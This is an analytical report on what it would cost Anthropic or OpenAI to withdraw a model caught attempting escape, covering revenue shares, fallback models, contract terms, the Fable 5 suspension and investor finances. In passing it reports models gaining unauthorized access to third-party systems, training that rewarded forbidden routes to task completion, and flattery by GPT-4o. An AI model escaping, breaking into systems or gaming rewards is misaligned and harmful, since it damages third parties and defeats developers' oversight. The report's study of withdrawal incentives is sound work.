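Anthropic sells several models less than six months old at the same time, so 0.8 is a ceiling for any one of them. The best public evidence on individual models comes from Ramp, a payments company that tracks what its business customers spend on AI. Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of those customers' spending on Anthropic's models in the month after it returned to sale, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models.

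Ramp warns that businesses in this sample are somewhat more technical than average, so Fable 5's true share was probably lower. The published figures are also not fully consistent. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reproduces a Ramp breakdown for July that puts Fable 5 at 8.0% and Opus 4.8, the largest earner, at 28.0%, but the ten models listed add up to only 63%. If the missing 37% was divided among them in the same proportions, Fable 5's share would be nearly 13% and Opus 4.8's about 44%. If Ramp's customers are similar to Anthropic's other customers, withdrawing Fable 5 in July would have affected about 8% to 13% of Anthropic's revenue, and withdrawing Opus 4.8 about 28% to 44%. Most of the other models on the list earned less than Fable 5.

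A developer's most capable model may therefore be much cheaper to withdraw than an older one. If Anthropic had kept half of the spending on Fable 5, losing the model would have cost it under 6% of its revenue. For comparison, the company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic has told investors that it expects stronger enforcement to shrink that share.

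A model's share of spending can change quickly, so the revenue lost by withdrawing it depends heavily on when the escape attempt happens. Opus 5 went on sale on 24 July and took 3.5% of that month's spending. By late August it had overtaken Fable 5, according to Hammond (2026), the *Financial Times* article Willison was writing about. A developer that catches a model in its first week on sale gives up very little current revenue by withdrawing it. Two months later, withdrawal could cost several times as much, and more customers will have built things on the model. Developers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as safety reasons, to look hardest for trouble just before and just after a launch.

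### How much a fallback keeps

*k* is the share of customers' work that moves to the fallback, multiplied by the fallback's price relative to the withdrawn model's. If 80% of the work moves and the fallback costs half as much for the same work, *k* is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

Withdrawing Fable 5 could have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue even if every customer had moved the same work to its other models, because those models cost less on average. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that Ramp's businesses bought from Anthropic but 11.4% of what they paid Anthropic, so it brought in about twice as much per token as Anthropic's other models. At those models' average price, Anthropic would have kept only about half of the Fable 5 revenue. But that average includes small, cheap models, and customers who had chosen the most expensive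 model would probably have moved to the next best one, which costs more than the average. Anthropic would therefore have kept somewhat more than half.

GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its revenue, so it cost slightly less per token than OpenAI's other models did on average. OpenAI could have moved Sol's users to another model without earning less per token, and *k* would have depended almost entirely on whether they were willing to switch.

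Losing the newest model would probably be only an inconvenience for many customers, who could go back to an older one. Analysts and investors told Hammond that Fable 5 sold slowly because of its price and because older models can handle most of what businesses need. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, a venture capital firm with close to $1 billion invested in Anthropic. Accel gains if investors believe that Anthropic's sales don't depend on its most expensive product, but the spending data support his claim.

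But it has also become easier for customers to leave. By February 2026, 16% of businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier, according to Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist. A company with accounts at both can send its work to the other developer the same day a model is withdrawn, without approving a new supplier or signing a new contract. Those customers would compare Anthropic's fallback, an older model, with the best model that anyone else sells.

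Assuming that *k* is 0.5 is more plausible for the withdrawal of one model than of all the recent ones. If Anthropic withdrew every model less than six months old, the remaining models would be ones that had earned less than 20% of its revenue. To keep half of the withdrawn models' revenue, they would have to earn another 40% of the original total, so their sales would have to triple while rivals were offering current models. Businesses were still buying Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in July, but the two together accounted for only 2% of spending. Customers may have passed them over only because something better was available at a similar price, but it still seems optimistic to expect half the revenue to stay.

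### When the fallback comes under suspicion

A fallback model can share the newest model's fault even if neither helped to build the other, because a developer trains successive models on much of the same data and with many of the same exercises. If one of those exercises rewarded models for finishing a task by any route that worked, including forbidden ones, every model trained on it may have learned the same behavior. An escape attempt by the newest model is therefore evidence about its predecessor too, even if the predecessor has never tried to escape. The older model might have the same tendency but have lacked the skill or opportunity to act on it.

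The incidents of 2026 show that a fallback model sharing the withdrawn model's fault is a practical worry. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in Financial Express (2026), "four of our models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems", in sessions with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The developer's four models made the same kind of mistake, although the badly configured tests explain some of the resemblance, and newer models later misbehaved less often. Shared training is therefore a reason to suspect that the fallback has the fault, but it doesn't establish that it does.

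Suspicion of the fallback model raises *s* and lowers *k* in the formula. Taken at face value, the July breakdown implies that if Anthropic had caught Fable 5 and moved its users to Opus 4.8, the withdrawal would have affected 8% of spending. If Anthropic then came to suspect Opus 4.8 too, the withdrawal would affect 36%, and the weekly loss would rise from about $50 million to about $235 million even if the next fallback kept half the money. It would probably keep less, since the next model down is weaker and more customers would find it inadequate. The developer may therefore have a strong financial incentive to believe its fallback is sound just after learning something that makes this less likely.

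The formula can also be used to estimate the cost of testing a fallback model before moving customers to it. Suppose Anthropic withdrew all its recent models and offered no replacement for two weeks while it checked whether the fallback had the same fault. Those two weeks would cost about $2.1 billion, compared with $1.0 billion if it had moved customers to the fallback immediately. A developer that had already tested its older models for the behaviour could avoid most of the extra cost of roughly $1 billion.

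A fallback that shares the withdrawn model's fault could still be safer. If it is much less capable, it may fail at harmful actions that the newer model would complete, and a developer might reasonably sell it with closer monitoring. But customers want a fallback that is nearly as good as the model they lost, and a more capable fallback keeps more of their spending while also being more able to cause harm.

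Customers can also become suspicious of a developer's other models without any evidence of their own. If a bank's security team hears that one Claude model tried to escape, it may suspend all Claude models until it knows more. Test results from the developer would help, but the team may trust them less so soon after the incident.

### What a withdrawal saves

Lost revenue overstates the damage, because some costs fall too. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic pays those companies a fee on those sales. Reuters' analysis of the 2025 accounts, carried by Business Standard, put the fee at about 16 cents per dollar. If that rate still holds and the withdrawn models earn the same share of their revenue through the marketplaces as the others do, Anthropic would save nearly 8% of the lost revenue, or about $0.5 billion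 on a loss of $6.8 billion.

Computing capacity is a much larger cost, and harder to account for. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. It owes most of its capacity payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so switching off a model would seem to save almost nothing.

That would be right for a company with spare computing capacity, but Anthropic has been short of it. In the third quarter it obtained $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long-term ones and were a main reason for the quarter's operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Chips freed by withdrawing a model could replace some of those purchases. If they replaced half, Anthropic would save $2.5 billion in a quarter, more than a third of the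 $6.8 billion.

This saving would arrive late, because even short-term commitments have to run out first. A two-week withdrawal might save nothing. The saving would also be smaller when the fallback succeeds, since serving customers who move to another model would still take chips. It would therefore reduce losses more in the table's worst cases than in the mild ones, because Anthropic would have the most idle machines when it lost the most sales.

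The developer could use the idle computing capacity to run thousands of copies of the suspect model in a sealed environment and find out what it does, to test the fallback, or to train a replacement. These uses wouldn't appear in the accounts as savings, but they have value. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that without enough computing capacity it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately. Whether a developer should train a replacement before it understands the fault is a separate question. The freed capacity would still offset some of the financial cost of the withdrawal by speeding up the work needed to end the withdrawal.

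### Customers who don't come back

The formula's last term covers revenue that stays lost after the model returns. If Anthropic permanently lost 5% of its revenue, that would cost about $65 million a week, or $3.4 billion a year, at third-quarter levels. After a 13-week withdrawal in the middle case, this lasting loss would take two years to match the $6.8 billion lost during the withdrawal. After a two-week withdrawal, which would cost about $1 billion directly, it would exceed the direct loss in 16 weeks. A developer considering a short withdrawal should therefore care more about how many customers it drives away than about the sales it misses during those weeks.

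The revenue lost in a withdrawal would depend most on the largest customers. Anthropic's top five accounted for 21% of its revenue in the third quarter, each spending an average of about $55 million a week. Losing one customer of that size would cost nearly $3 billion a year. Anthropic warns that its top customers "may vary spend levels period to period". They are also the most able to pay engineers to move their systems to another developer, and the most likely to have already arranged an alternative.

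A withdrawal could reduce Anthropic's revenue even from customers it keeps. The company's prospectus warns that customers could spend less, switch to cheaper models or adopt open-source ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). A withdrawal would push customers to try all three. A company that has spent two weeks on a cheaper model and noticed no difference may stay on it, whether it comes from Anthropic or another developer.

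When a developer is growing rapidly, a departing customer's current spending may understate the revenue the developer would lose. A group of existing Anthropic customers that spent $100 in September 2025 was spending about $900 a year later, even after accounting for those that cut back or left. A customer that left in September 2025 would therefore, on average, have been spending about nine times as much a year later had it stayed. That growth is unlikely to repeat, and Anthropic tells investors that it doesn't expect to keep growing at comparable rates.

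The only direct evidence of the effect on revenue is thin but mildly reassuring. Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's limits on Fable 5, but recovered afterwards, with the run rate rising from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and had earned very little, so Anthropic mostly lost growth it would otherwise have had. Withdrawing an established model would put more existing revenue at risk.

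### Does revenue follow the newest model?

If customers always move to the newest and best model, a developer that withdraws its newest model will lose more than that model's current share of sales, because it will also stop growing. Anthropic encourages this view by saying in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. New versions of Claude have also usually brought new sales.

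OpenAI offers a way to check, because it launched three important models in about half a year and they were not equally popular. GPT-5.6 came out in July. By late August, OpenAI's revenue run rate had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to Hammond. GPT-6 followed in September, and sales surged again. Users liked the next model, GPT-6.2, less, and the run rate stalled at about $50 billion for two months. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was largely to blame, in a report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). One early tester wrote that he "genuinely hated" some aspects of it, though he praised others (Forlini, 2026).

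So growth does seem to follow new models that people like. But when the new model disappointed, OpenAI's customers had no better OpenAI model to move to for two months, and on the whole they kept spending as much as before. Customers in a rollback would be in a similar position, with the important difference that they would be losing something they already used. If they behaved the same way, *k* would be well above 0.5 for the first couple of months, and the main cost would be the growth the developer missed.

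Competitors also released models around the same time. Google's Neon came out in late November to good reviews, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI also earns part of its revenue from subscriptions, which fall slowly, and from advertising in ChatGPT, which recently reached a run rate of $3 billion and would presumably continue after a change of model. Two months may have been too short for unhappy customers to leave.

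Anthropic's growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to models that people disliked, including Opus 4.8, and partly to an impressive rival from OpenAI. Yet Ramp's businesses spent more on Opus 4.8 in July than on any other model. Customers evidently keep paying for a model they complain about if it does the work they need. By contrast, Fable 5 was the most capable model on sale, but most businesses chose something cheaper.

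Reports of OpenAI's revenue run rate differ by about $20 billion. In September, Axios reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion. The *Wall Street Journal*'s account implies about $50 billion at the end of that month, and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company had finished the third quarter with close to $50 billion. None of these accounts explains the gap. Forlini explains that a run rate can be extrapolated from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own. Hindustan Times describes a measure that adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. The gap could arise because a projection from the busiest days after GPT-6's launch would be much higher than one from the whole month, but that is a guess.

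The lower figure is better supported, because a named executive gave it on the record. If OpenAI had been at $70 billion in September on the same measure that gave $50 billion in November, its revenue would have fallen by more than a quarter after GPT-6.2. That would mean customers are far less loyal to a developer with a disappointing model than the rest of the evidence suggests.

According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s figures, OpenAI finished November nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion and a shortfall of roughly $0.24 billion a week, almost half of what Anthropic would lose each week in the middle case. OpenAI fell that far short without withdrawing anything. However, its plan may have been too ambitious, and the outlook may have been a target for the end of December, with a month still to go.

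## What customers lose and what their contracts allow

When a developer withdraws a model, any software that customers have built on it can stop working. Make, whose customers assemble automated workflows from ready-made parts, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Each customer had to find the affected steps and choose another model. This was an ordinary retirement that Anthropic had announced two months in advance.

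A customer can switch models quickly by changing the model name in its code, but checking that the new model does the job takes longer. OpenAI advises programmers to run representative requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. Some customers have also fine-tuned a model, which means training their own version of it on their own examples. When OpenAI shuts down the underlying model, it shuts down those versions too. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to new work in January 2027, so a customer that loses a fine-tuned model after that may be unable to make another one with OpenAI.

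Customers with this much to lose might be expected to have contracts that protect them. The standard contracts mostly protect the developer.

### Suspension without notice

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend any part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once it has fixed the problem. It accepts no liability for anything the customer loses during the suspension.

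A model that attacked Anthropic's own servers would clearly be a risk to the services. If the model instead broke into a stranger's computer while Anthropic's servers ran normally, a customer could argue that the services were never at risk. Anthropic could reply that it can't safely run a service when it doesn't know what the model will do next. Anthropic's argument seems stronger, especially because the clause requires only a reasonable belief.

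OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement lets it suspend access when necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". OpenAI may do so without prior notice where reasonably necessary, but it must try to keep the suspension narrow. It also promises to help restore access once it has verified that the customer has resolved the problem. That wording suits the abuse of a customer's account better than a fault in the model, which no customer can resolve. OpenAI would probably rely on the clause anyway, but a customer with good lawyers would have some basis for challenging it.

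Redwood Research recommends an explicit right to disable a model, and neither clause goes that far. Anthropic could add such a right to its standard terms fairly easily, since it can change them on 30 days' notice. Customers that negotiated their own contracts would presumably have to agree to it.

### Notice before retirement

Both companies have published policies for permanently retiring models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and it gave between 60 and 62 days for every retirement it scheduled in 2026.

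OpenAI promises six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In June 2026, it also promised on its *Deprecations* page to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. By November it had removed that promise, perhaps only to tidy the page, but customers now have no written assurance of any notice if OpenAI withdraws a model for safety reasons.

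OpenAI has also given less than the six months' notice that its policy seems to require for generally available models, without citing an emergency. On 14 October it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. Both appear to be generally available models, and OpenAI had given six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. A customer on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". A month after the announcement, OpenAI had not changed the date.

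Anthropic's retirement page would hardly slow an urgent withdrawal, even though it has no exception for safety and lists Fable 5 as available until at least 9 June 2027, a date it describes as tentative. Anthropic could suspend a model and give 60 days' notice of its retirement on the day it found the fault. Customers would lose the model at once, and Anthropic would still have kept to its contract and its notice period.

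### Who pays for the outage

The standard terms leave most of the cost of a withdrawal with the customer.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension without notice | Allowed if the services are at risk; reasonable efforts to notify | Allowed in a security emergency; reasonable efforts to notify |
| Notice before retirement | At least 60 days | Six months, three months or about two weeks; less for safety |
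| Refunds | None promised for a suspension | Fees non-refundable, with limited exceptions |
| Credits for poor service | None in the standard terms | In some enterprise agreements |
| Liability | No lost profits; at most 12 months' fees | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

A newer edition of OpenAI's agreement took effect in January 2026. Extracts in *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, show that OpenAI kept its clauses on refunds, lost profits and the customer's right to leave.

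Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $100,000 a year and loses $2 million of business while a model is off. The suspension clause rules out any claim. Even if the customer got around that clause, it couldn't recover lost profits or the cost of a substitute, and its recovery for anything else would be capped at $100,000. Anthropic's business customers also agree to settle disputes by arbitration and give up the right to join a class action, as far as the law allows, so small customers with the same grievance would each have to bring their own case.

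In *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, Redress Compliance complains that companies sign AI contracts worth $500,000 a year with no guarantee of uptime, the share of time for which a service works. Redress is a consultancy that negotiates such contracts, so it stands to gain from pointing out the gap. The developers' own documents largely support its complaint, though some OpenAI customers get better terms. OpenAI says that eligible enterprise agreements may provide credits when answers are too slow, but it doesn't promise any speed for GPT-6 Astra, even to customers who pay extra for its Fast mode.

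Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gives a firmer guarantee. According to Redress Compliance's *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, it credits customers with 10% of the month's charge if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% if it falls below 99%. In a 30-day month, uptime falls below 99% after 7.2 hours of downtime, so a three-week outage within that month would earn the same credit as an eight-hour one. A customer spending $100,000 a month would get at most $25,000. The customer might get nothing if only one model were withdrawn because, according to Redress, Microsoft measures only whether the service answers, and it could still answer requests for the other models.

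Buying through a reseller doesn't guarantee more warning before a model is retired. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, normally sets its own retirement schedule but may change it to follow Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Customers on OpenAI's Scale Tier probably have the strongest claim if a model is withdrawn. They pay in advance for a fixed amount of capacity on one specific version of a model, for at least 30 days, and OpenAI commits to 99.9% uptime. If OpenAI withdrew that version, it would fail to deliver what it had sold them. Even then, it would most likely owe only credits or a refund for the unused weeks, which is a small sum compared with the sales it would lose.

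The standard contracts don't forbid a sudden withdrawal or make it very costly. The developer's main cost is the revenue it loses when customers leave afterwards. The biggest uncertainty is the private contracts of the largest customers, who can negotiate penalties that the standard terms don't include. A handful of these customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

### Which customers can leave at once

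Anthropic's standard terms let a customer end the agreement at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. A customer that pays by use can also stop sending requests without giving notice.

OpenAI customers who have committed to a minimum spend over the term of their contract have less freedom to leave, because OpenAI treats that commitment as non-cancellable, with limited exceptions. They may be able to leave under a clause covering updates that materially reduce what the service can do. OpenAI must tell the customer about such an update, and the customer then has five business days to decide to leave, on 30 days' written notice.

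If a withdrawal counts as such an update, the short window could work against OpenAI. A customer that waits two weeks to see whether the model comes back loses this right to leave, so a cautious customer would give notice in the first week. OpenAI could avoid some of these departures by offering a good fallback model, since it could then argue that the service was not materially worse.

Leaving could also be expensive. When an agreement ends early, the customer must immediately pay any unpaid part of the minimum, unless it ended the agreement "for cause", in which case it owes nothing more. A customer that has promised $12 million over a year and spent $5 million when OpenAI withdraws the model may owe the other $7 million if it leaves without cause. A breach of contract that OpenAI failed to fix within 30 days would surely qualify as cause, but an update that made the service worse might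 not. A customer would therefore have a stronger case for leaving without paying the rest once a withdrawal had lasted more than a month, particularly as OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation.

Minimum commitments delay a developer's loss. If a customer moves its work to a rival, the developer's revenue holds up until the contract comes up for renewal. The customer would meanwhile be paying for a service it wasn't using, so a developer that wanted to keep it would probably offer concessions the contract doesn't require. Anthropic would have much less of this protection because most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use.

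### The Fable 5 suspension

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how customers respond to a sudden withdrawal, although the cause was a government order rather than an escape attempt.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June along with the less restricted Mythos 5, which it gave only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June it disabled both models for every customer but kept all its other models available. Most Fable 5 users could go back to whatever they had used the week before.

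The Mythos 5 partners probably lost more. Anthropic describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so no fallback would have been as good. On 26 June, two weeks after the suspension, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted its export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

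Many who complained about the suspension blamed the government. Dozens of security executives signed an open letter calling the disputed capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode, argued that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers. The law firm Steptoe noted that Anthropic also apologised to its customers. Steptoe advised other firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model, because this one had disappeared without warning and nobody knew for how long.

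Customers that follow this advice will keep a second model ready, perhaps from another developer. The next suspension would then hurt them less and give them less reason to object, but they would also find it easier to leave the developer permanently.

There is little evidence that customers were compensated for the outage itself. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) says Anthropic was "reportedly" offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. If this second-hand report is right, the offer went to people who had recently paid more and might have felt misled, a group that is cheap to compensate when a model is only three days old.

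Anthropic improved its terms for customers after the model came back. At first, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to pay extra. Hours before the deadline, after a backlash, Anthropic extended the offer to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). It then extended the offer again, to 19 July. From 20 July, it permanently included the model in its more expensive plans and gave other subscribers a one-time $100 credit, according to Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026). Willison attributes the change to competition from OpenAI's newest model.

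Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* describes the credits as easing the move to paying by use, so they were not compensation for the suspension. But subscribers had considerable leverage, since within three weeks of the model's return they had gained two extensions and a lasting change to the plans.

Some users soon reported that the returned model refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic promised to make its new safety filter more accurate over the following weeks. A developer that brings a model back after an escape attempt should expect the same complaints, and would have to resist loosening the restrictions that made the return possible.

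The effect on the business is harder to measure. In early October, Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) described a version of the prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm", including among existing and prospective customers. Anthropic also warned of material revenue losses, but tied these to its earlier dispute with the Pentagon and the president's order that federal agencies stop using its models. Reuters reported no figure for what the Fable 5 suspension had cost. Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that customers thought less of Anthropic.

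Fable 5 was in several ways an easy model to withdraw. It had been available for only three days, so few customers can have built anything important on it. They also had a familiar fallback and could blame somebody other than the developer. If Anthropic withdrew a model that had been on sale for six months because of an escape attempt, it would probably have none of these advantages, except perhaps the fallback.

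### The GPT-4o reversal

Customer protests can lead a developer to bring back a model it has withdrawn, as happened with GPT-4o. Many people used the 2024 model as a companion as well as a tool. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users who valued the older model's tone protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

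OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had restored GPT-4o after feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers, who wanted more time to move creative work to another model. These customers had no contractual right to GPT-4o, but their complaints persuaded OpenAI. It could easily reverse the withdrawal because it still had the model and had not withdrawn it over a dangerous incident.

The second retirement went ahead on 13 February 2026. OpenAI had announced it on 29 January, so the "ample notice" was 15 days. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people by the estimate in Fortune (2026). Some were deeply attached to it, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. Even if all 100,000 had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $24 million a year, less than 0.1% of its current annualised revenue.

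Business customers could keep GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, inside Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular task), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could keep using versions of it through the API, and the last of those versions are not due to shut down until January 2027.

The main change between August and February was that the two models had been on sale side by side for six months, and nearly everyone had moved. A developer that has just caught an escape attempt can't offer that overlap, because it is withdrawing the model to stop people using it. It would face something closer to the August protests, with many more dependent users than OpenAI had in February.

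A developer with evidence that its model tried to escape would also have a much better reason to give users than OpenAI had in August, when it asked people to accept a product they liked less. The developer could publish the evidence and say what would have to happen before the model returned. Some users would still object, particularly if they suspected the developer really wanted to save money or sell them something newer. But once it had explained its conditions for bringing the model back, the developer would find it harder to abandon those conditions after a weekend of angry posts.

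### Would customers punish a developer for keeping the model on sale?

So far, pressure from customers has encouraged developers to keep models available. Developers would also face some pressure to withdraw a suspect model if customers left those that kept selling it.

In two cases, the individual subscribers who complained wanted fewer safety restrictions, which is not encouraging. GPT-4o had a reputation for excessive flattery, and its remaining users complained about the extra guardrails OpenAI had built into the replacement. Fable 5's users complained about its new filter. But both groups were reacting to restrictions on their own conversations, and they may feel differently about a model that breaks into computers.

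The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that large customers can leave a developer quickly. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two fell out earlier in the year, Roytburg reports. It was in a public feud with the company and had reason to make the figure sound impressive. It also left over a disagreement about military use, not because it thought the models were unsafe, so the case is weak evidence of whether a safety incident would make large customers want to leave.

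Anthropic's run rate kept climbing in the three months after it disclosed the July break-ins, which indirectly shows that customers did not leave in large numbers. But they had little reason to leave, because the break-ins did not involve the safeguarded versions they were buying. The company's fast growth may also have hidden some customers leaving or spending less.

A business customer would have more to fear if the suspect model had access to the customer's systems. A coding agent may be able to read a company's source code and run commands on its machines, and under the standard contracts the company would bear most of the losses if the agent misused that access. Anthropic caps its liability at 12 months' fees for this kind of harm as well as for outages, and it promises to defend customers only against third-party intellectual property claims. Customers that understood these terms would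 have another reason to switch the model off themselves.

The law could also make continued sales riskier than a withdrawal. OpenAI's limits on liability don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A company that suspends a model to prevent harm is unlikely to have committed either. If the company keeps selling a model it knows tried to escape, and the model then damages a customer's systems, the customer has a serious argument that the limits don't apply.

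Customers notice an outage within minutes, but they won't learn of a model's escape attempt on the developer's own computers unless somebody tells them. Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawing the model would permanently lose a developer 5% of its revenue, and that continuing to sell it would lose 20% if the attempt became public. Keeping the model on sale then has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is 2% of revenue.

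A rule that required developers to disclose escape attempts promptly would raise the chance of exposure to close to 100% and the expected loss from continued sales to nearly 20%. In this example, a developer that cared only about revenue from its customers would then withdraw the model.

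## Whether investors and lenders would tolerate a withdrawal

Developers depend on investors as well as customers, because they commit to computing capacity years before they earn the money to pay for it. A withdrawal could leave a developer unable to pay its bills, lower its value, or lead investors to overrule its leaders. Anthropic is now well protected against running out of money and against a shareholder revolt. A fall in its value is much more likely, and the main harm would be that its growth plans become harder to finance.

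### Could Anthropic pay its bills?

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The total is about $132 billion. Asianet Newsable gives a broader figure of $146.6 billion, which presumably includes longer-dated investments the company could sell.

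The November share sale raised another $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the rest went to its co-founders, who sold some of their own shares. Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Adding both sums to the lower cash figure gives about $237 billion, before subtracting fees and Anthropic's spending since September.

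Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. At that rate and with no revenue, the $132 billion would have lasted almost two years, and $237 billion would last more than three. The middle case estimated earlier, a 13-week withdrawal of all the recent models, would cost about $8.1 billion at October's pace of sales, or only 3.4% of the $237 billion. Even a full quarter without sales would cost about $20 billion.

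Anthropic's costs are rising, so its third-quarter spending understates what a year without revenue would cost. It owes about $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is about $17.5 billion a quarter, compared with roughly $10 billion in the third quarter. Its other expenses were about $7.5 billion that quarter. If those stayed the same, a year without revenue would cost around $100 billion, and Anthropic could pay for two such years.

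Anthropic is financially stronger than headlines about its losses suggest. In the first nine months of 2026, it reported a net loss of $104 billion but an operating loss of $1.26 billion. CNN Chile attributes $94.3 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Anthropic didn't pay that money to anyone. Such notes can turn into shares, so they become a larger liability on paper as the company becomes more valuable.

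Anthropic also has few conventional lenders. Its debt consists of $6.2 billion in convertible notes issued to Amazon. Lenders will matter more if Anthropic starts borrowing to pay for computing. The investment company Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). Companies with that rating pay more to borrow than investment-grade companies do, and a withdrawal would presumably raise Anthropic's borrowing costs further.

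### Contracts that depend on growth

Anthropic's larger debts are to its suppliers. Under a take-or-pay commitment, a company pays for computing capacity whether or not it uses that capacity. The supplier can then build a data centre knowing that someone will pay for it, and the customer gets capacity that might not be available later.

Anthropic has about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus cited in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Some run until 2045. Google's part alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of the prospectus. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without a fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's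 *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

Anthropic has to pay about $447.5 billion of the total before the end of 2030. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the first year and the remaining $378 billion over the following three and a quarter years, an average of $116 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October was $81 billion. The company expects to be much larger by the time these payments are due, so it has signed contracts that its present revenue could not cover.

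A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could survive about four years without that growth, and that it would then be in serious trouble. If its revenue froze at $81 billion a year, it signed no new contracts, and its other expenses stayed at $7.5 billion a quarter, it would take in about $344 billion and spend about $575 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. The $231 billion gap would use up almost everything it now has, with nearly $450 billion of commitments still to come. This calculation leaves out the payments without a fixed amount.

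A withdrawal that only delayed Anthropic's growth would cost much more than the sales it missed. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. Galaxus calculates that if growth continued at that rate, the next four quarters would bring in about $200 billion. If revenue instead stayed flat for one quarter and then grew at the same rate, the total would be about $133 billion, more than $60 billion lower. By comparison, the direct loss in the middle case was $6.8 billion, based on third-quarter figures.

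Growth of 47% a quarter is unlikely to last, and Galaxus itself expects it to slow. At 15% a quarter, the same delay would cost about $13 billion. The size of the pressure therefore depends on the revenue forecast. An executive who expects revenue to double within a year will think a 13-week withdrawal painful, and one who expects it to quadruple will think it extremely expensive, though neither would expect imminent bankruptcy.

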